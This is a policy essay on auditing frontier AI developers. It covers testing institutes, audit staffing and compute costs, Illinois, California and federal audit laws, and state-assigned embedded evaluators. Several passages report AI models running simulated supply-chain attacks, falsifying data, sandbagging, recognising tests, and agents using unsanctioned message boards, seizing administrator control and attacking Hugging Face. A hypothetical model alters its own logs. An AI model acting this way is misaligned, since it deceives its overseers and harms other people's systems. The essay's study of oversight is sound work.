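The institute also tests for deceptive behaviour. In simulations made public in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects. It carried out these supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). No real systems were involved.

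At that rate, ten independent runs would miss the behaviour only about 3% of the time, so even a small audit should catch it. Detecting the rarer data falsification that Apollo observed requires a far larger test. The simulations also provide little evidence about whether Astra would deceive its developer or its testers, since the fake identities were aimed at other people.

In a letter to the prime minister in late November, the institute acknowledged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's own sandbagging game is part of the evidence for these limitations.

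### How many people a universal regime would need

If a law required an audit of every major model from every large developer, the number of auditors needed would depend on how many developers the law covered, how often they released models and how deep the audits went. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so four major models per developer each year is a reasonable middle assumption. At that rate, eight developers would release 32 models a year.

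The amount of work each audit would take is less certain. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a week of an auditor's time costs $10,000 including overheads, that would pay for 30 to 60 person-weeks. An audit at the second level, at $1 million or more, would take at least 100. Auditors would also have to keep building new tests. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, so a team of five would have spent about 110 person-weeks on it. The table below combines these assumptions and adds back-checks, as in Gujarat, on a fifth of the testing and auditing.

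| | Light regime | Middle regime | Heavy regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Major models per developer each year | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Person-weeks to test each model | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Person-weeks a year to audit each developer's records and practices | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Person-weeks a year to build new tests | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Person-weeks a year for back-checks | 110 | 704 | 2,400 |
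| Total person-weeks a year | 860 | 4,824 | 15,600 |
| Full-time auditors, at 44 working weeks each | 20 | 110 | 355 |
| Cost of staff a year | $9 million | $48 million | $156 million |

In the middle regime, for example, testing takes 32 × 60 = 1,920 person-weeks and auditing the developers takes 8 × 200 = 1,600. Back-checking a fifth of the testing and auditing takes another 704 person-weeks, and new tests take 600.

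Brundage and colleagues estimate that there were a few hundred full-time safety evaluators in January 2026. If there were 300, the middle regime would need more than a third of them, and the heavy regime would need more than all of them. The field has probably grown since, but many of these people do research that auditors depend on and could not simply switch to audits. The heavy regime may also be closer to what a proper audit requires. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. AI agents could reduce the hours needed, mainly by reading transcripts, but people would still have to check their work.

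CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 34 auditors at the assumed rate, with nothing left for computing. The UK institute could afford the staff for the middle regime and have roughly $40 million left, but it would have to give up most of its other work.

Computing costs depend heavily on what the auditors are looking for. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, twelve runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. But ruling out a deception rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no deception. At the same price per run, that many runs of one scenario would cost about $504,000, a little more than the computing OpenAI gave METR for its August investigation. Testing 32 models on one scenario would cost $16 million a year, and ten scenarios would cost $161 million. Short tasks would be far cheaper, but the misconduct at OpenAI in July happened during very long ones. A government that wanted to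 test for rare deception would therefore probably have to make developers supply the computing.

### Should governments do the auditing?

Government testers have an advantage in that they can use secret information about how real attackers work, but private evaluators can do serious cyber testing without it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest category. The advantage is smaller still for deception, because an auditor doesn't need secret intelligence to see whether a model falsified research data. Secrecy also makes a result less useful as public assurance, since outsiders cannot examine a classified benchmark.

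A tax-funded auditor does not have to please a paying client but, like METR, it still depends on developers for access. OpenAI could refuse to give the UK institute its next model, or provide only a version with the safeguards on. Anyone can run openly released models, but the developer's records remain private. Governments also have their own interests. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. NIST says CAISI's functions include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. This gives CAISI a reason not to publish findings that foreign regulators could use against American companies.

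The best argument for government auditors is that a law can give them the authority to compel access, although neither institute has much legal authority now. In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman urged Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing, but not to make companies obtain approval before a release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Opponents of approvals worry that officials would delay useful products for poor reasons, and the disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6 partly support this concern. But a law could give an institute the right to see a model, its raw chains of thought and the company's test logs, while still letting the company decide when to release. The institute would then no longer depend on the company's goodwill, and this right would be much harder to misuse than a power to block releases.

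Political direction is a more serious objection, as CAISI's experience in 2026 shows. Supporters reply that Congress could protect CAISI by writing its role into law. This would help, but a statute did not protect the PCAOB's board and budget from the SEC. A legal duty to publish every assessment by a fixed date might protect CAISI better, because officials would have to break the law openly to suppress a finding. The duty would need a narrow exception for details that would help attackers.

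Low pay limits how many experts a government can recruit, but it does not keep all of them away. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A few people may accept lower pay for work they consider important, but a regime that needs 110 auditors cannot count on finding that many who will.

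Governments may also be too slow. The UK institute expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models beat it the first time the institute used it. In its November letter, the institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes this passage, which the prime minister read to MPs. Under the US order's 30-day limit, a test that takes 60 person-weeks would need about 14 people at once. Private evaluators such as Apollo have the same difficulty, and often less time. A permanent institute can at least build tests between releases without waiting for a contract.

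The staffing figures support using government staff where their legal authority matters most, which is in back-checks that repeat other auditors' tests. In the middle regime, back-checks take 704 person-weeks a year, or 16 people at a cost of about $7 million. CAISI could afford these staff on its present budget, if Congress gave it the right to repeat the tests and developers had to supply the computing. Private auditors would then have to do most of the original work.

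## Laws that require or license private auditors

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the first American state to require private audits of frontier developers, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. California has since passed two laws on who may audit AI, but neither makes developers hire an auditor. A bill in Congress would require audits, license some of the auditors, and stop states from adding their own audit rules.

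### What Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois act has the same thresholds as California's SB 53, so its audit requirement applies to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward this total, which prevents a wealthy parent company from avoiding the law through a small subsidiary. These developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. For a company that crosses the threshold later, the duty starts 90 days after it crosses.

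Illinois will begin requiring safety frameworks on the same day it begins requiring audits, so the first auditors will have little record of compliance with the Illinois law to examine. But California has required similar frameworks since January 2026, so the companies concerned should have two years of records when the audits begin. The Illinois act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

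According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers only one section of the act. That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with it. This gap is strange because an auditor who can see the company's monitoring records would be well placed to work out when staff learned of an incident.

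The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs the report.

The act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, promises in its framework to run a deception test before every release, but tests only three of the four models it releases in a year. Auditors might disagree about whether that is substantial compliance, but any auditor should describe the missed test as a material deviation. Readers will therefore probably learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict.

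### Who may audit, and what they may see

Under Illinois law, each developer chooses its own auditor, and the state does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence from the developers.

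Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest. Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an evaluator that also sells the developer advice, or one that accepts free computing, as METR did in August. The act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client or the share of its revenue that may come from that client, and it does not provide for back-checks. Many auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the old system there required certification and rotation.

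Developers must give auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. The wording does not mention the models themselves or interviews with staff. Developers may require auditors to work on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could read a policy document under those restrictions, but would find it hard to analyse thousands of long transcripts. An auditor who could not copy the files would need the developer to provide AI tools for reading them, as OpenAI did in August. The act sets no separate penalty for refusing access, though the state could argue that an audit done without access does not meet the law's requirements.

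Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed. Even if the two state offices ask for the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the state might obtain it later through a lawsuit. But the act gives auditors no channel to the state, so an auditor who thinks a redaction hides the main finding has no obvious place to complain.

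Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit starts at $1 million, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the cost of a thorough one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Developers may be deterred more by the embarrassment of having no report to publish.

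A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, and the audit report could supply the evidence. Cooley warns clients that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and may matter in lawsuits. These risks make the audit more powerful than the fines suggest, but they also give a developer a strong reason to prefer an auditor who words findings mildly. The act does not penalize auditors for poor work.

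### Auditing without a standard for deception tests

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the established rules for auditing financial statements. Some of these rules carry over well to AI audits. An AI auditor can plan the work, draw a random sample of test logs, document the evidence and decline to take management's word for important facts.

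But a financial auditor also has accounting principles to compare a company's accounts against. No equivalent exists for deception tests, so an auditor can use the auditing standards to check that Harrow ran 1,000 tests, but not to judge whether 1,000 was enough or whether Harrow's model Tern recognised them as tests. "Best practices" might eventually fill this gap. An auditor could already cite the guidance from government institutes or the proposed assurance levels, but could also ignore both and still comply with the act.

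The audit therefore mainly covers whether a developer keeps its own promises, but it might also cover the quality of deception testing in two ways. First, every framework must describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If Harrow's framework doesn't mention this risk, the auditor can report a deviation. But the act requires only a description of Harrow's approach, so Harrow could comply by describing a weak test.

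The ban on false statements is more promising, because it falls within the audited section. Suppose Harrow announces that its testing has ruled out dangerous deception, but it ran only fifty rounds of a quiz that was obviously a test. An auditor could reasonably report that the statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Harrow could invoke the same good-faith exception as in SB 53, or avoid the problem by making a weaker claim.

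The law makes developers' existing promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less in their frameworks. If Harrow commits to 3,000 runs and a limit of 0.5%, an auditor can easily tell whether it broke the commitment, whereas it can hardly fail if it promises only to "assess deceptive behaviour as appropriate". Harrow could also loosen a precise commitment before the audit, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. A regulator could counter this incentive by setting minimum contents for frameworks, but Illinois gives no agency that power.

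A compliance audit is still useful. With current methods, auditors can find that a company skipped a test it had promised or that a safety team lacked the authority to act on a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic has also proposed a regulatory framework that asks for more than Illinois requires. Independent evaluators would publish their own reviews, stating whether they disagree with the developer's main claims about risk and whether its redactions were appropriate. In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit report and chooses the redactions.

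### California prepares the auditors first

California legislators had tried several times to make AI audits compulsory. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to be audited every year, but the final law did not. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that no AI audit requirement had yet passed in the state. It suggested that a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups explained why. They called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

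This objection is largely right about the shortage, but its case for waiting is circular. Few people will start an audit firm while nobody has to hire one, and legislators hesitate to require audits because there are few firms. Illinois is creating the demand and giving the market about 18 months to respond. California is starting with the supply. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out how a private auditor can gain and lose official standing.

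SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, measurements and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

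The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Reasons to consider include failing to follow appropriate standards, misrepresenting facts in an audit report, having a conflict of interest, keeping inadequate records and letting cybersecurity lapse. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on any change in funding that affects their independence. The agency could use these reports to check whether an IVO has come to depend on one or two developers.

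AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the agency specified information, pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions, and their professional board investigates complaints against them.

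The legislature weakened one of the bill's protections. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job there days after signing the audit report. The general independence rule might still exclude a recent employee, but that is now a matter of judgement. The original rule would have been useful because developers often hire evaluators, but it would also have reduced a very small pool of auditors.

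The registry may not cover much of the work that matters for detecting deception. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a check on whether Harrow follows its framework under SB 53, but an outside experiment on whether Tern falsifies data would probably count only if it were part of such a check.

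### From a shield for developers to evidence in court

SB 813 was a very different bill when it was introduced in February 2025. It would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and a certificate would have created a legal presumption that could protect the developer in a lawsuit, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. If Tern were certified and injured someone, the court would presume that Harrow had met its obligations, and the injured person would have to show otherwise.

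Supporters of such a shield can argue that it gives developers a reason to volunteer for strict audits. But a certificate from a lenient auditor would give the same protection as one from a demanding auditor, and the developer would choose which to hire. The experience of Gujarat suggests that developers would tend to choose lenient ones. A shield would make sense only if somebody other than the developer chose the certifier and repeated some of its tests.

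The law that passed contains no presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Harrow could tell a jury about its audit, and the jury could decide that the audit had failed to address what mattered. The law also states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California.

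SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO and gives no legal protection to those that do, so their reasons for hiring one are modest. A developer might want evidence for a future lawsuit or a way to reassure customers and insurers. Other laws may provide a stronger reason. Illinois does not require auditors to have a California designation, but a developer that needs an Illinois auditor in 2028 could cite the auditor's designation as proof of competence. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and its registry opens a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may have no official credential from any state.

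The June 2026 version of the bill would also have created a seven-member commission to set a minimum standard for AI systems and a higher, voluntary one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency, with working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which addresses the objection about expertise. But it focuses on auditors' qualifications and drops the state's own standards for a safe system, so California will be able to decide who is competent to judge a deception test before anyone has defined what a good test is.

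Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Legislators in Virginia (HB 797) and in the Massachusetts Senate (Section 164) have also considered private AI auditing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, the latest step recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

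Unlike the Illinois act, the bill separates whether developers follow their own frameworks from whether those frameworks are adequate. All large developers would need a yearly audit of their compliance, in terms that often match the Illinois act word for word. The very largest would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks and the resulting safeguards are good enough. The table shows the differences, using the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

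| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | Any competent third party | An IVO with a federal licence |
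| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with the law's duties and its framework? | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the government gets | A redacted report | A redacted report and an unredacted copy | The full report, when the developer gets it |
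| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill's spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models but has barely begun to sell them, which would not be covered in Illinois. Under the bill's daily fines, a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

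Even the compliance audit would go further than the one in Illinois, because auditors could examine personnel and systems as well as documents. More importantly, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The official could require every framework to include a deception test, with a minimum number of runs and a measurement of evaluation awareness. Harrow could then no longer pass its audit with a framework that promised little. But the bill does not mention such a test, so whoever held the office would decide whether to require one.

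### Licensing the assessors

To obtain a federal licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its staff, subcontractors, benchmarks and methods, how it would keep those methods up to date, and how it would get developers to correct problems. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The developers that hired IVOs would still pay them, which makes independence from the industry hard to achieve. Under the bill, the under secretary would set the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report each year on how independent the IVOs are.

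The conditions for keeping a licence are unusually demanding. The under secretary would have to revoke it if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO might lose its licence on the last ground if every current model could recognise its deception tests. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

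This gives an IVO a more direct reason to be strict than Illinois or California does. It resembles the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat, except that the penalty depends on someone else discovering the failure. The under secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, and these could serve as back-checks, but the bill does not require any or specify that a different IVO must do them. The rule could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

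The standard that IVOs must apply is also hard to use. The bill treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Tern would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If Tern has a 1% chance of causing one, the expected loss is $10 billion and Tern passes. At 3%, the loss is $30 billion and Tern fails. No existing deception test can distinguish between those two probabilities, especially if Tern may recognise the test. Two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could seek out the more optimistic IVO.

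The bill does give IVOs a right to continuing access, which METR lacked at OpenAI. They could see unredacted materials and question staff, and any confidentiality rules would have to be "narrowly tailored". They would have to disclose any material limit on their access. Their assessments would cover internal use as well as public release. If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, they would have seven days to report it to the government and the developer.

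An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in an administrative hearing and then in court. The law now lacks a connection between testing a model and blocking it, and this process would supply one. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, which might make such decisions less arbitrary than the government's were in 2026.

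The bill also contains a liability shield, but it protects the auditors. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is sensible, because a small non-profit could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might refuse the work. But the shield would also cover ordinary carelessness, so the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The California trade groups instead wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, because it would keep auditors in business and still make them pay for carelessness.

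Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the assessments might take a long time to start. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one with capacity for the work. If no applicant met the standard, the largest developers would undergo only the compliance audit.

### Limits on state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much larger text by the same two representatives. They released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of that draft.

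Under the draft, CAISI, the American testing institute, would have licensed the IVOs and reviewed their findings. Large developers would have hired an IVO twice a year to check both compliance and adequacy. The FRONTIER Act requires the adequacy check only for the very largest companies and moves licensing to the new under secretary. These changes probably make the scheme more practical, given how few evaluators there are, but nobody would judge whether smaller frontier developers' deception tests are adequate.

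The draft also included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Trahan had faced significant criticism over the ban before the text appeared, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft as a whole, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

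The FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws covers fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But the sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit, and it lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. The Illinois audit could therefore disappear before or soon after it begins. States would keep a role in enforcement, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers.

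The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A single audit would save scarce auditors from checking nearly identical duties several times. Illinois's act already offers a less drastic way to achieve this. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits. The voluntary testing arrangement in President Trump's June order would not qualify, because it requires no such audits.

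The Illinois approach would also let the state keep its own audit in force if the under secretary wrote weak rules or licensed no IVOs, which the FRONTIER Act's limit would not allow. CAISI's troubles in 2026 suggest that such a federal failure is a realistic worry. Congress could address it by suspending state audit laws only once federal audits were taking place.

OpenAI endorsed IVOs in September 2026, which makes a federal licensing system more likely. The endorsement doesn't settle whether developers would accept the most important parts of such a system, because a developer could welcome licensed auditors and still want to choose them, pay them and limit what they see. None of these laws and bills stops developers from choosing their auditors. The FRONTIER Act does the most to compensate for this, by sending assessments directly to the government and putting an IVO's licence at risk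 if it misses a serious failure.

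## State-assigned evaluators inside companies

California legislators have proposed that the state, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would have the state assign embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access, to the developers that spend the most on frontier AI. Its terms may change before either house votes on it.

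### What the ASSURE Act would require

The bill began with an executive order. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdowns (Felix Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The agencies reported two months later, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

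AB 1 would amend SB 53, California's existing safety law. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. The public therefore learned about these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

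The bill would cover more companies than SB 53 does. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *RTFB* (2026), it would apply to models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the current threshold. The strictest duties, including the embedded evaluators, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Like the FRONTIER Act's spending test, this would cover companies with little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties.

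Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal research model ran most of the agents that carried it out. Even an assessment before internal use may come too late for misconduct during training, where OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

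Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Illinois allows 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only once somebody has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took at least a week to trace the July attack to its own models.

Bauer-Kahan's office says in its summary that the state would assign the evaluators. It doesn't say who would pay them, which records they could see or what they would have to keep secret. The bill has a separate section on how the arrangement would work. Pay, access and secrecy terms matter as much as who appoints the evaluators. If a state-assigned evaluator worked under the terms OpenAI gave its outside investigators in August, the evaluator would be more independent than those investigators but would have no more access than they did.

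An evaluator checking a developer's deception testing would need to search the logs directly, run the models, read their raw chains of thought and speak to staff without a manager present. Developers would have good reason to demand secrecy, since the evaluator would learn how they train their models. A secrecy duty could forbid the evaluator from publishing trade secrets or taking them to a competitor. It should not restrict what the evaluator tells the state, because the developer could then use it to suppress a finding.

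Embedding evaluators would require few people compared with auditing every model in depth. If California placed three evaluators at each of eight developers, it would need 24. At $10,000 per evaluator per week, for 44 working weeks, they would cost about $10.6 million a year. The small number of companies is also an argument for using public employees. In a critique of another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

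California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would start in 2028. Moses notes that an earlier start would require a two-thirds vote or another special route. Congress could override the law. The draft Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state laws could conflict with California's plans, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's narrower limit would probably affect AB 1 too.

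### Emergency orders

The bill would let the California Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. Newsweek reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. The power to suspend training would fill the gap left by the risk assessments, since the state could act before a developer used the model.

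The disclosure orders may be more useful than the suspensions. In July, an order to preserve and hand over the full message board might have given investigators a copy from before agents gained administrator control of the computers that ran it. The state could issue such an order on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken one would do the developer little harm. A suspension should require much stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could halt a product that many people rely on.

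Suppose an evaluator at Harrow, the invented developer, confirms that its model Tern falsified data in four of 1,000 test runs. This would justify more testing, but hardly an emergency order. If Tern had altered its own work logs and broken into another company's computers, the state would have a strong case for suspending it. Many results would fall between these two cases, and an evaluator who had followed Tern for months could explain them better than an official reading an incident report for the first time.

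Harrow could release Tern without the state's approval, so the emergency power would not amount to a licensing system. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the weakness of a different design, in which a federal evaluator must test each model but cannot block it. The developer may release the model if the evaluator misses a deadline, so the strength of the testing requirement depends on whether the evaluator has enough staff to keep up. California could stop a model after release, but it would need enough expertise to know when to do so. The bill includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of that expertise.

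A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would go further by letting the same emergency office limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. An embedded evaluator could compare those reports with the training runs the company had disclosed and ask about any large discrepancy.

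### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar a month earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Five to seven people could complete a 60-person-week test in that time, whereas a 30-day limit would require about 14.

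This went beyond what Anthropic had asked for in June. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the essay called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. But under Anthropic's accompanying framework of the same title, developers would engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Evaluators stationed inside the company could also examine what it had left out of those reports.

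David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. The charge is somewhat plausible here because large developers can afford compliance staff, already know the few qualified evaluators, and would have the most influence over any technical standards. Under AB 1, a smaller company that crossed the lower computing threshold would also have to assess its models and report incidents, though it would not get embedded evaluators.

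Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier labs, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The cost of the evaluators supports this. Even if a company just above the $100 million line paid the whole bill for three evaluators, it would spend about $1.3 million a year, or 1.3% of its research budget. Amodei's waiting period would also apply first to the company with the strongest model, which could help its rivals catch up. Sacks's charge would apply better to a standard that only the largest companies could meet, and legislators should watch for one when regulators write the detailed rules.

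Some employees of the affected companies support the California bill. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's Jason Wolfe and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda among those who welcomed it. These are individuals, and Nanda was still hoping that Google would support the bills, though critics could take their support as a sign that the industry expects to benefit.

"Regulatory capture" can also mean that inspectors start to see matters as the company does. Embedding evaluators in a company makes this more likely, since they would spend every day with the people whose work they check. Nuclear power, banking and aviation have all faced this problem.

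### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

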